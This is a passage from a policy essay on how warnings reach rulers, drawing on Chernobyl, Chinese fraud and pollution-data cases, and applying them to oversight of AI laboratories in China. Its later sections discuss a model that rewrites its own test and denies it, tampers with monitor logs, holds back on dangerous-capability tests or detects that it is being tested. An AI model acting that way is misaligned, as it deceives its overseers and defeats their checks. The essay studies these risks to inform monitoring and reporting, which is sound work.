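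Cherkashov had some reason for calm, because in the tests, dropping the 24 emergency rods had added only about 3 percent of the reactivity at which a reactor runs away. But he did not describe a situation in which the effect could matter or connect it to the 15-rod rule, so a plant director could have read the letter without learning that the shutdown button might fail. The proposed limit was also flawed, since the regulator's commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods.

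Nobody added the limit to the operating instructions or changed the rods. The IAEA's advisers found a widespread belief that the conditions that would make the effect important would never occur, and concluded that people had apparently forgotten the matter.

Under the engineer's rule, this is mainly a case of low q, the chance that the alarm is real. Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because two institutes had put the problem in writing. The warning stopped with the chief designer, who alone could change the rods and would have had to admit that his design was wrong. The difference between the two letters fits fairly well with Levitt and Snyder's observation that people report bad news more easily when they did not cause it, although the Kurchatov Institute shared responsibility for the reactor.

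Other checks were missing too. Until the early 1980s the Soviet nuclear regulator was a division of the ministry whose reactor it was supposed to judge. The rules required designers to list every departure from safety standards, but the designers of Chernobyl's fourth reactor listed none of its departures, so nobody worked out precautions against them.

### The night of April 26

Chernobyl's staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly run the reactor's pumps when the reactor's power unexpectedly fell almost to zero. To bring it back up, they withdrew so many rods that the margin dropped to about 8, a figure investigators calculated only afterward. At 1:23:40 a.m. the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason the commission could not establish. Three seconds later the alarms for excessive power went off, and within ten seconds fuel channels were bursting.

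The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods probably contributed decisively, but that nobody could be sure what began the surge. The design institute maintained that the rod effect was too small to have caused the surge alone. The advisers also blamed the operators, who had changed the test on the spot and left the rods in positions from which even well-designed rods would have shut the reactor down badly. The commission belonged to a regulator that had been criticized over Chernobyl, so it may have been inclined to stress the designers' mistakes, but its account of who knew about the rods rests on dated letters.

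The operators' ignorance is harder to dispute. Bryukhanov told the country's leaders that he and his staff had trusted the emergency button, and that he had not known the reason for the 15-rod rule. He had presumably received the 1984 letter, but it did not explain the rule. The commission believed that operators who knew the danger might not have taken the risk.

### What the Politburo heard

On July 3, 1986, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, questioned the officials involved. A member asked Gennady Shasharin, the deputy energy minister in charge of nuclear plants, whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers," he answered, as Mikhail Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev recorded in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986). Shasharin said there had been great resistance, including from Anatoly Aleksandrov and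 the Academy of Sciences.

Aleksandrov was president of that academy and director of the Kurchatov Institute. He also chaired the council that, in June 1986, blamed the accident entirely on staff errors. An engineer at Kurchatov who wanted to take a complaint above the director would have found Aleksandrov in charge at the next two levels as well.

Engineers could also suffer for reporting problems. Nikolai Dollezhal, who had designed the RBMK, objected publicly in 1979 to building nuclear plants in densely populated areas. Gorbachev recalled that officials had judged Dollezhal incompetent and humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign journalists. A junior physicist had little reason to expect better treatment than the reactor's own designer. Plant staff also had money at stake. According to the working notes in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July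 3 1986* (1986), the director received double pay for meeting the electricity quota, and other employees' pay also depended on output.

The ministries were still protecting themselves that day. Alexander Meshkov, first deputy head of the ministry that designed the reactor, had chaired the first inquiry into the accident. He insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. When Gorbachev asked who was responsible for the 104 failures at Chernobyl in the previous five years, Meshkov replied that the plant belonged to the energy ministry.

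Gorbachev said the Central Committee could have prevented the accident if it had received correct and timely information. It had received some warnings. The Wilson Center Digital Archive lists a KGB report to the committee from February 1979 on construction faults at Chernobyl, and one of the committee's own departments reported on them a month later. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, a May note by the Moscow KGB officer Samoilov (1983), named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous plants because they lacked emergency cooling or a protective shell. The note does not show who received it. The KGB therefore gave the leaders a way around the normal reporting chain, but its officers could not recognize the most important fault. They could see that equipment was missing, but they would have needed a physicist to tell them about the control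 rods.

The meeting gave other officials little reason to be as candid as Shasharin. Gorbachev dismissed his suggestion to close some reactors as not serious, deplored the officials' arguing in front of the Politburo, and proposed a strict reprimand for Shasharin. The reprimand was for his ministry's poor work, but his colleagues had just seen him punished after admitting what he knew.

### How the flaw came out

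Soviet leaders soon had the technical explanation. V. P. Volkov, who headed an RBMK safety group at Kurchatov, blamed the reactor's design in a letter to Aleksandrov on May 1 and in another to the country's leaders on May 9. By the end of May, Shasharin and other energy ministry experts had also blamed the rods in writing. Yet in Vienna that August, Soviet delegates told foreign experts that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff, and did not mention the positive scram. Western nuclear spokesmen, anxious to reassure their own publics, also stressed human error, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

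Outside analysts then found the flaw by calculation. Some could reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data only by adding another cause, and they found one in the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, but the full record of the letters became public only in the early 1990s.

Within six weeks of the accident, the Soviet authorities ordered plants to keep the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core, add absorbers and double the minimum margin to 30. Because these changes could be ordered so quickly, they were probably technically feasible in 1984. But they made the reactors less economical, which was one reason not to adopt them before an accident.

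### Hanxin, a success that was fake

In China's Hanxin chip project, the expert in charge invented good news. In 2003 Chen Jin presented a digital signal processor, a chip that handles data such as sound, as a Chinese breakthrough. Chen was a 35-year-old engineer who had returned from the United States three years earlier. He taught at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and became a national hero almost overnight, according to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006). A panel of eminent experts endorsed the chip, and state research money followed. Chen's team later announced three more generations of it.

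According to MDWiki's *Hanxin*, a weak source but consistent with press accounts from the time, the first chip was really made by Freescale, a former Motorola subsidiary, and had its original markings sanded off. An anonymous writer posted the accusation on a university internet forum in January 2006. The Ministry of Science and Technology began an inquiry the same month, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). In May the university dismissed Chen, and the government canceled the project and recalled its funds.

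Chen and anyone who helped him disguise the chip knew about the fraud. A team member who reported him would have put the laboratory's money at risk and accused a celebrated professor whose university shared his fame. The whistleblower also could not count on Chen losing his post. Fang Shimin, a well-known campaigner against academic fraud, told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Research fraud rampant in China*, that the higher a cheat's position, the more easily he escaped investigation. A Tsinghua University professor told the newspaper that many cheats kept their posts even after exposure. Posting anonymously greatly lowered c, the cost of reporting.

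The warning would have had to get past the university, which had a stake in Chen's success, and a ministry whose experts had already approved the chip. The panel's approval was weak evidence because Chen had chosen what its members saw. They needed chips picked at random and tested by people he did not employ. Outside experts face the same problem when an AI institute invites them to watch its model pass tests prepared by its own staff or by the model.

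However, the Hanxin fraud was easier to expose than a hidden hazard, because a skeptic could compare the chip with Freescale's. The RBMK's flaw appeared only when the reactor was in an unusual state.

### Wenzhou, where nobody may have known

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signaling equipment, which then kept registering an occupied stretch of track as empty. The State Council's inquiry, published that December, found serious flaws in the equipment's design and in how the Ministry of Railways had approved it. It held 54 people responsible, including Liu Zhijun, who had led the rapid expansion of high-speed rail as minister until he was dismissed for corruption five months before the crash.

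There is no clear evidence, as there is for Ignalina, that an engineer had found the flaw beforehand. Railway staff knew that evening that the signals were faulty, and the inquiry criticized their response. But the designers may have missed the flaw because nobody tested the equipment thoroughly. If so, the failure was at the first of the seven links, where the engineer has to notice the problem.

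An engineer who noticed the problem and reported it would have been asking the ministry to delay a project on which it had staked its reputation. The ministry was also the wrong place to take the warning, because it built and ran the railways as well as regulating their safety. The government abolished the ministry in 2013 and gave its commercial and regulatory work to separate bodies.

The ministry could not hide the crash, but it might have controlled the explanation. Passengers and residents posted pictures online, including some of machines burying part of a wrecked carriage, and many people suspected a cover-up. Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site five days after the crash and promised an open inquiry. Public anger probably made it harder to sustain a narrow explanation, such as bad weather.

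### Zhou Enlai's questions

The most encouraging example comes from China's nuclear weapons and space programs, which Premier Zhou Enlai supervised from late 1962 through a special commission of senior officials. Before important tests, he called in the scientists and engineers as well as their ministers and asked them in detail what might go wrong. Participants recalled that he pressed them to be thorough.

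Sun Jiadong, who led the design of China's first satellite, later described one such meeting, held in 1969 during the Cultural Revolution. Workers had been attaching badges of Mao Zedong to the satellite's instruments, which added weight and interfered with cooling. Removing them could have looked like an insult to Mao, so engineers were afraid to suggest it. Sun raised the problem with Zhou. By Sun's account, Zhou remarked that even in the Great Hall of the People, officials thought carefully about where to hang Mao's portrait. He told Sun to explain this to his colleagues, but didn't order the badges removed. Sun's colleagues took them off, and the satellite flew successfully in April 1970.

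Several features of these meetings made honesty easier. The engineer spoke directly to someone who could act, without going through intermediate officials. Zhou had not designed the equipment, so he had no mistake to defend. His answer also gave the engineers political protection. The truth would soon come out regardless, because everyone would see whether the rocket or bomb worked. In the engineer's rule, c was low and d, the chance that somebody would trace a silence back to her, was close to 1.

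An AI program could copy the direct meetings but not the certain test, because a deceptive model might perform well at its launch.

Most accounts of Zhou's meetings come from participants' memories and official commemorations, and he could follow only a few projects this closely. His protection also had limits. He did not order a list of scientists for the authorities to protect until after a mob from a rival faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading missile materials scientist, in 1968.

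### Warnings that leave no trace

Investigators search the files after something has gone wrong, so nearly all the known warnings are ones that people ignored. Suppose engineers in some program send 100 warnings, their superiors act on 90, and 2 of the other 10 end in disaster. Historians will find only those two and may conclude that the superiors never listened. The same bias affects the evidence from the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger. These cases can show how warnings fail, but not how often they do.

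Hindsight also makes the important letter stand out. In 1984 the rod effect was one of many technical problems with the RBMK, and the designers did not know which would destroy a reactor. The evidence on China's cases is filtered further. Outsiders know about Wenzhou mainly what the State Council chose to publish, whereas the Soviet files became public largely because the system that kept them was collapsing.

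Soviet engineers' warnings were evidently heeded in some cases. After measurements at the first RBMKs showed that they became unstable as their fuel aged, the authorities decided in 1976 to use richer fuel and install better automatic controls. Cherkashov's letter also mentions that plants had already cut the graphite sections off certain automatic control rods. But neither remedy required telling operators that their emergency shutdown might fail.

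## How rulers get information past their own officials

Zhou Enlai could question engineers in person because he followed only a few projects. A ruler who wants firsthand information from a whole country needs permanent channels that bypass officials, and China's leaders have built many of them. Jie Gao's study *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) describes their common principle, which is that authorities collect the raw data themselves so that it does not pass level by level through officials who have reason to make it look better. The survey teams that reduced false growth figures worked this way, as did the disease-reporting system that hospitals in Wuhan failed to use.

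Those hospitals answered to local officials. How useful a bypass channel is depends heavily on who enters the information and who has power over that person.

### Inspectors, petitions and hotlines

The Party sends central inspection teams to provinces, ministries and state-owned companies, usually for a month or two. The teams read files, interview officials one at a time, and take letters and calls from the public. Since 2013, team heads have served for a single round and teams have had no fixed territory, which gives local officials little chance to win an inspector over. Local officials cannot keep a team out, but they can tidy the files and remind their staff that they will still be in charge after the team leaves.

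One drawback for the ruler is that frightened officials stop making decisions, since any decision may be held against them later. Central teams also visit most places only about once every five years, so a new hazard could go unnoticed for a long time. And Party inspectors look mainly for corruption and disloyalty. If they saw a log showing that a test had been rewritten, they would probably miss the problem, just as KGB officers noticed missing equipment at Soviet reactors but not the fault in the control rods.

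Citizens can also take a grievance to government petition offices, which exist at every level up to Beijing. Most petitions concern land, wages, pensions or the police. The higher office often sends the complaint back to the government it is about. Superiors also used to judge provincial leaders by how many petitioners from their province reached Beijing. Local governments responded by sending men to the capital to catch petitioners and take them home, sometimes after holding them in unofficial jails. Judging officials by these counts gave them a reason to block one of the central government's own sources of information. In 2013 the national petition office stopped ranking provinces by the number of petitioners.

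Hotlines are harder to block, because nobody has to travel and a computer records each call. Since 2019 Beijing's city government has ranked its subdistricts by how many callers they contact, how many problems they solve and how satisfied the callers are. The number of calls about a problem such as broken heating is useful information that no subdistrict can alter. The satisfaction scores are less reliable, because an office can raise them by pestering callers instead of solving their problems.

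### Threatening to tell

Chinese officials care what their superiors hear, according to an experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*. The researchers posted a request for help on the government web forums of 2,103 counties, nearly three-quarters of the total. The fictional writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had a sick mother and a son to support, and that their neighborhood committee had refused them Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit.

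Each county received one of four versions of the request at random. One was the request alone. In each of the other three, the man also said either that he would have to report the problem to higher-level officials, that he and others in the same position would work out what they could do together, or that he was a long-standing Party member.

| Added to the request | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
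|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40% | 26% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 36% | 25% |

Both threats clearly raised the reply rate, while the effect of claiming Party loyalty was too small to distinguish from chance. The hint of collective action also made counties more likely to reply publicly. The threat to tell higher officials did not clearly increase public replies, and Chen and colleagues suggest that counties facing it prefer to settle the matter privately and keep the bad news from spreading.

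So the threat improved the counties' behavior without informing anyone above them, because a man who gets an answer has less reason to write to the province. This may satisfy a ruler who wants the man to get an answer, but it doesn't show a ruler how many counties wrongly refuse the benefit. The counties also controlled the forums. Fewer than 5 percent published posts without reviewing them first, and the office in charge reported to the head of the county government.

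The experiment measured replies, not whether anyone would have received money, and some of the extra replies only deferred the request. The request was routine and accused nobody of a crime. An engineer who threatened to go to the ministry would be in a weaker position than the unemployed man, because the engineer's employer could demote him or take away his access to the evidence, and the county had no such power over the unemployed man.

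### Reporters, secret and public

Journalists at Xinhua, China's state news agency, and at other official media write some stories for the public and others, called internal reference reports, for officials only. These reports can cover protests, accidents and corruption that the newspapers leave out, and they carry little political risk for the ruler because the public doesn't see them. Local officials have no formal right to stop them, but correspondents live among the people they write about and need their cooperation, and editors decide which stories deserve a leader's time. Correspondents would also have little chance of seeing a log file inside a closed AI laboratory.

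*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a dictator's choice of how much press freedom to allow. A free press lets him see which officials are doing their jobs, so he can reward and punish them accurately, but it also helps citizens discover how bad things are and perhaps unite against him. A ruler who lives on oil revenue depends less on competent administration, so he gains less from a free press. As the model predicts, media were less free in countries with more oil, especially in dictatorships.

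Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) explains why a ruler might permit some critical reporting but not all of it. In his model, the regime lets journalists investigate lower-level officials and adjusts how much they may publish. It allows more when people are fairly content, because the stories improve local government and are unlikely to set off unrest. It cuts back when tension is high, so the ruler gets less information from the press when there is most to know.

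In 2003 Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, reported that a young graphic designer named Sun Zhigang had been beaten to death in a local detention center for migrants. Within two months the central government abolished that form of detention. The next year a Guangzhou court jailed two of the newspaper's senior managers for corruption, which many Chinese journalists regarded as revenge. The central government had used the story, but local officials kept enough power to deter other editors. That helps explain Zhuang's finding that newspapers play down scandals involving senior officials from their own province.

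### Secret letters to the emperor

From the 1720s, senior provincial officials in Qing China could bypass the bureaucracy by sending the emperor confidential letters, called palace memorials, that nobody else was allowed to open. Miao, Noe and Yan (2025), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, compared 8,035 of these letters about floods, droughts, locusts, epidemics and other disasters with county and prefectural chronicles, which were local people's records of the same events. Officials had still concealed 54.7 percent of the disasters. Once, the emperor found locusts inside the Forbidden City while his ministers insisted there was no locust plague.

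A province had up to three top officials, who wrote about 80 percent of the reports. Each could expose the others, but could suffer if the others found out. In Miao and colleagues' model, two officials both stay silent if the court is unlikely to discover the disaster by itself.

| Circumstance | Change in the chance of concealment |
|---|---|
| Censors, whose job was to accuse other officials, were active | 20 points lower |
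| The disaster hit several provinces | 18 points lower |
| An anti-corruption campaign was under way | 9 points lower |
| An official was at the end of his career | 9 points lower |
| The Grand Council, the emperor's inner group of ministers, controlled appointments | 6 points higher |
| One of the emperor's trusted ministers was involved | 27 points higher |

The Grand Council mattered because its members might learn who had written what. Cao Xibao lost rank after he accused a retainer of the powerful minister Heshen. Sun's model of censorship, in which the agent with the best reputation hides the most, would predict the result for trusted ministers. That result may also reflect fear, since an official who reported a disaster under a favorite's administration risked retaliation from someone the emperor would believe.

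The share of concealed disasters is probably less exact than it looks, because some events in the chronicles may have been too minor to report to the emperor, and officials may never have learned of others. The comparisons are more informative. They suggest that a secret channel to the ruler works poorly when the only people who can use it must keep working together. Censors and neighboring provinces helped because they were outside that group.

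A confidential line from an AI institute to the center could also expose the person who used it. If four people had seen the log file and the leader's office called about it, the head of the institute would suspect those four. The leader could protect the engineer by ordering routine inspections of several institutes at once, but that would delay his answer.

### The letter that began the 863 program

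Scientists have occasionally reached China's leader directly. In the early 1980s the United States, Western Europe and Japan launched large programs in advanced technology, and Chinese policymakers disagreed about whether to follow at once or build up the economy first and import what they needed. One night in February 1986, according to the Shanghai outlet Kankan News, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun visited the optics specialist Wang Daheng at home, and they talked until morning. With the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the automation expert Yang Jiachi, they wrote a proposal that China begin tracking foreign advances immediately, with whatever money and people it could spare.

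The proposal, dated March 3, reached Deng Xiaoping through his son-in-law, who worked as Wang Daheng's assistant. On March 5 Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a prompt decision. Over the next six months the State Council held seven meetings and had more than 200 experts examine the plan. This led to the 863 program, named for the year and month of the proposal. The government folded it into a broader national research program around 2016. Deng personally approved the 863 program, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*.

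The four scientists' message reached Deng in two days without passing through any official. But this channel depended on a family connection and on who the senders were, since all four had worked on China's nuclear weapons, missile or satellite programs. They were also asking for a new program, so nobody would be embarrassed if Deng agreed, and many scientists stood to gain. In the engineer's rule, r was high and c was low.

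Marshal Peng Dehuai also wrote privately to Mao, in 1959, and Mao destroyed his career for criticizing an existing policy. In January 1989 the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi sent Deng a letter, which the 8964 Museum reproduces, asking for an amnesty for political prisoners. Deng did not grant it, and that June Fang took refuge in the American embassy. The comparison with 1986 is imperfect because Fang's request was political and he was already in disgrace. Still, Deng's quick reply in 1986 is weak evidence that a letter about a failure in a state program would get the same welcome.

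Eminent scientists outside the institute could probably warn the leader about AI in general, but they would not know about the rewritten test unless someone inside told them.

### Blue-sky days

Rulers might be able to avoid relying on frightened informants altogether by using instruments. Air pollution is the best-studied case in China, because researchers can compare the figures cities reported with the readings the central government later began to receive automatically.

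Chinese cities were graded partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, studied daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Under the rules for 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's environmental assessment. If p was the share of blue-sky days, a city with automatic monitoring equipment scored

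20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

A city got no points if fewer than 30 percent of its days were blue-sky days, and full marks if more than 85 percent were. Between those limits, each additional blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. A city gained nothing by slightly understating pollution on a very dirty day, but it could gain a little on each of the many days that had just missed the cut-off.

As with the death ceilings, a sharp break at the cut-off is suspicious because no city can control its air so precisely. Ghanem and Zhang found such a break in about half the cities for PM10, the coarse dust that was usually what kept a day from counting as a blue-sky day. They found none for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom did.

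The suspicious readings were more common on days with little wind and good visibility, and a good score is easier to believe when the air looks clear. Ghanem and Zhang call their results evidence consistent with manipulation, and they had no independent measurements to confirm it. Their test does account for the possibility that cities shut factories to reach their targets, which would produce more days somewhat below the cut-off but not a sharp break at it. A later paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated.

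Many cities already had automatic instruments, but local officials handled the readings until the central government automated the reporting too. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared PM10 levels just before and just after the change in each city. Reported pollution rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. If under-reporting explains the whole gap, a city with a true reading of 135 had been reporting 100, but some of the gap may have come from poor equipment. Residents also searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

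Local officials then began manipulating the monitors' readings. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that seven people entered a monitoring station in Changde, Hunan province, and two of them sprayed water on the equipment. The environment ministry found similar spraying at nine stations in seven cities within two months. Officials in Xinyu, Jiangxi province, parked mist cannons near a station to wash dust out of the surrounding air. The ministry explained that local leaders had felt great pressure over the air-quality assessment, according to *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018).

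Outsourcing the measurements did not remove the incentive to falsify them either. China's environment ministry opened environmental monitoring to private firms from 2015 because it reasoned that local protection bureaus should not judge their own performance. Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) describes how firms competing on price found it cheaper to make up the numbers.

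Even so, the ruler ended up better informed. Before automation, a clerk could alter a number every day and leave no trace. A team with a hose can distort one station's readings for only a few hours, and those readings then look odd next to those from nearby stations. Sometimes the culprits are also recorded. The ministry has since added satellites and AI to choose where to send inspectors. In 2025 it made nearly 40 percent fewer site visits, but a larger share of them found problems, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). The increase partly reflects better-chosen targets, so it doesn't by itself show that inspectors missed less.

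### Can AI replace honest subordinates?

An AI system has no career to protect and can process every report in the country. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn an old weakness of dictatorships into an advantage. Twentieth-century dictators collected more information at the center than anyone there could use, but machine learning might make that information useful by finding patterns in it. According to the summary in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, argues that AI also helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents, since a ruler who can automate surveillance has to trust fewer people.

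Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied to Harari in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) restates their argument that officials falsify data when their careers depend on it, and that an AI system trained on falsified data will repeat the falsehoods. Autocracies have far fewer critics, courts and newspapers than democracies to point out when an automated system has gone wrong, so its errors can reinforce themselves. Farrell concedes that the claims in the *Foreign Affairs* article were plausible but untested.

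Eddie Yang, a political scientist (not the Dali Yang who wrote about Wuhan), ran a test using ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. People who fear punishment leave sensitive things unsaid, so the model has few examples of them to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users invent puns, homophones and code words, which censors then have to learn one by one.

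The AI's accuracy fell most in crises, when people began to say what they really thought, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* More data from the same censored source hardly helped, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, helped a good deal. Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

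Eddie Yang's evidence concerns citizens and censorship, not officials and their superiors, but the mechanism probably carries over. If the center trained an AI system on ten years of summaries from its research institutes to pick out the worrying ones, the system would learn to treat a note that staff had strengthened evaluation procedures as routine, even when they had actually rewritten a test. The remedy that worked for Yang was data from people who were not afraid, and the closest equivalent here would be the raw logs.

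Unlike the sensitivity model he tested, recent AI models learn from text written all over the world, including accounts of cover-ups, so they may recognize an evasive summary even if every example from the ministry's own files is labeled harmless. They still could not recover a fact the summary leaves out.

### False alarms and red codes

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" that would remain even with honest data. Any system that predicts threats needs a threshold for flagging someone. If the ruler sets it low, the police pursue many innocent people, who come to resent him, but if he sets it high, he misses real opponents.

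The problem is worse because real threats are rare. In a city of a million people with 100 dangerous dissidents, a system that judges 99 percent of people correctly would flag 99 of the dissidents and 9,999 harmless people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Anastasopoulos and Lian correctly conclude that better AI cannot remove the trade-off, but it can make the trade-off much less severe. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the system would flag about 100 dissidents and 100 others, and a police force could check them all.

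The same arithmetic would apply to an automatic monitor that searches a laboratory's logs for deception. If one session in ten thousand contained deception, a monitor that was 99 percent accurate would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and the engineers would soon stop reading them. But a false alarm about a log file does far less harm than a false accusation against a citizen, because a second monitor or an engineer can check it and nobody is jailed in the meantime. The laboratory can therefore set a low threshold for raising alarms if somebody pays for the checking, though the head of the institute has reason to set a high one when there is a release date to meet.

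Local officials can also use an automated system for their own purposes. During the pandemic, China's health code rated each person's infection risk as green, yellow or red, and a red code could stop its holder from traveling. In 2022, customers of several failing rural banks in Henan planned to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from reaching the provincial capital. The central government saw the codes as medical data.

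### When the informant is the hazard

Harari later described a different danger in *Nexus* (2024), where he imagines an AI security system warning a dictator that his defense minister is planning a coup. If the dictator trusts the minister, he may be killed. If he always trusts the system, whoever or whatever controls its warnings can remove any official. A ruler who replaces his subordinates with an AI system no longer has to worry that they are lying, but he then depends on a single source that few people could contradict.

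This holds even if the system has no ambitions and is just wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Harari's example is a story, and he gives no evidence that it has happened. But the ruler would be in much the same position as with Egorov and Sonin's lieutenant, except that it is unclear what punishment could deter a machine.

In a state AI program, the leader might want to ask the model itself whether it had rewritten its test. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the model is safe. If it denies rewriting the test, his estimate should stay at 90 percent, because a safe model and one that deceives its testers would both deny it. A confession would tell him much more, since a safe model would rarely make a false one.

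The leader could ask a second AI system to examine the first. This would be better than waiting for an engineer to read the log, because a second system could read all the logs and would have no career for the head of the institute to threaten. It would help less if the institute had built both systems from the same data, because they might share a fault, and very little if the institute chose which logs to hand over. The leader would need people outside the institute to hold the records and run the check, like the survey teams that caught inflated growth figures.

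### What a sensor could measure in an AI system

The air monitors worked because the harm had a definition that anybody could check: PM10 is particles below a certain size, which an instrument can measure. Some alarming model behavior is nearly as concrete. A program can record a digital fingerprint of the test file before the model starts work, and a changed fingerprint shows that the file has changed. A separate computer can log every attempt to connect to an outside network. Electricity meters and chip records can reveal a training run that the institute did not declare. Sending these readings straight to an outside office would catch much of the behavior classed as acting outside permissions, without relying on an engineer to take the risk of reporting it.

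Deception is only partly measurable in this way. The model that denied touching its test was easy to catch because an independent record contradicted it, but often no such record exists. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills might lack them or might be holding back, and its score would be the same. A model that behaves well might have recognized that it is being tested. In these cases someone has to interpret what the model was doing, and an institute could dispute any interpretation it disliked.

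More parties could also use the water sprayers' trick. Unlike a city's air, a model that can rewrite a test may be able to tamper with its monitor by editing the log, if it has access to the computer that keeps it. The developers might also spoil the detector by accident. If they retrained the model each time the detector went off, they could not be sure whether they had removed the deception or taught the model to deceive in ways the detector misses. A quiet detector would then be weaker evidence of safety than when they installed it.

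## What AI developers in China must report and what they disclose

A ruler can learn from sensors or outside inspectors only what the laboratory has to hand over. As of December 2026, a Chinese company must tell the authorities within hours if it loses a million people's data, but it has no comparable duty to report that its model deceived its testers. Xi Jinping has begun to speak publicly about AI escaping human control, so there is now at least some demand for such news at the top.

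### What Xi has asked for

In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. He said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He also called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks, and arrangements for responding to emergencies.

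In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general.

Arcesati doubted that Xi meant by "control" what AI safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found one hint of worry about the models themselves in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and secondary risks of AI. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI.

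Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change in Chinese leaders' stance on AI safety. They used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI, if at all, because the danger seemed remote while Chinese models lagged behind. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expected it to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

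The engineer's superiors would also have to guess what Xi meant, and might decide that he was not talking about a rewritten test.

Xi's words should still make it a little easier to send a warning. In Prendergast's model, workers tell the boss what he already believes, and an engineer who reports a danger that the leader has spoken about is at least not contradicting him. But "AI must remain under human control" can also be read as a target, and an institute head who reads it that way would see a deceptive model as proof that he had failed to meet it.

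Other official signals have been mixed. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that studies AI safety. By September 2026 the regulator was flagging the risk. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) recounts that in the same month China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". The minister of state security also warned about advanced AI, but the models he named were American. An official who received a report of an uncontrollable Chinese model might reasonably wonder whether Beijing would see it as vigilance or as repeating foreign warnings.

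During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI (superintelligence) incidents". Beijing can use it for a Chinese incident only if somebody has told Beijing about the incident. The Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues for adding direct channels between companies and researchers, which would rely less on what each government knows.

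### Hours to report a network failure

The CAC's strictest reporting rules concern networks. Its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025, and apply to anyone in China who runs a network or provides services over one, which includes every AI laboratory. An operator that discovers an incident first grades it as ordinary, relatively major, major or especially major. The measures do not require it to report ordinary incidents, and the deadline for reporting the other three grades depends on who the operator is.

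| Operator | Reports first to | Deadline | Extra time to pass a major or especially major incident to the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The agency that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central government departments and bodies directly under them | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour |

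Reports of a major incident at a private company should therefore reach the CAC within five hours, and reports from an institute directly under a ministry within three. These deadlines are short for a bureaucracy, but the institute's report would still go first to the ministry that funds its work, so the rules speed up the usual reporting chain without letting a warning bypass it. The rules set no deadline for reporting a relatively major incident above the ministry or province.

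The grades depend mostly on damage that can be counted.

| Grade | People whose personal data is lost or stolen | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 100 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |
| Major | 10 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
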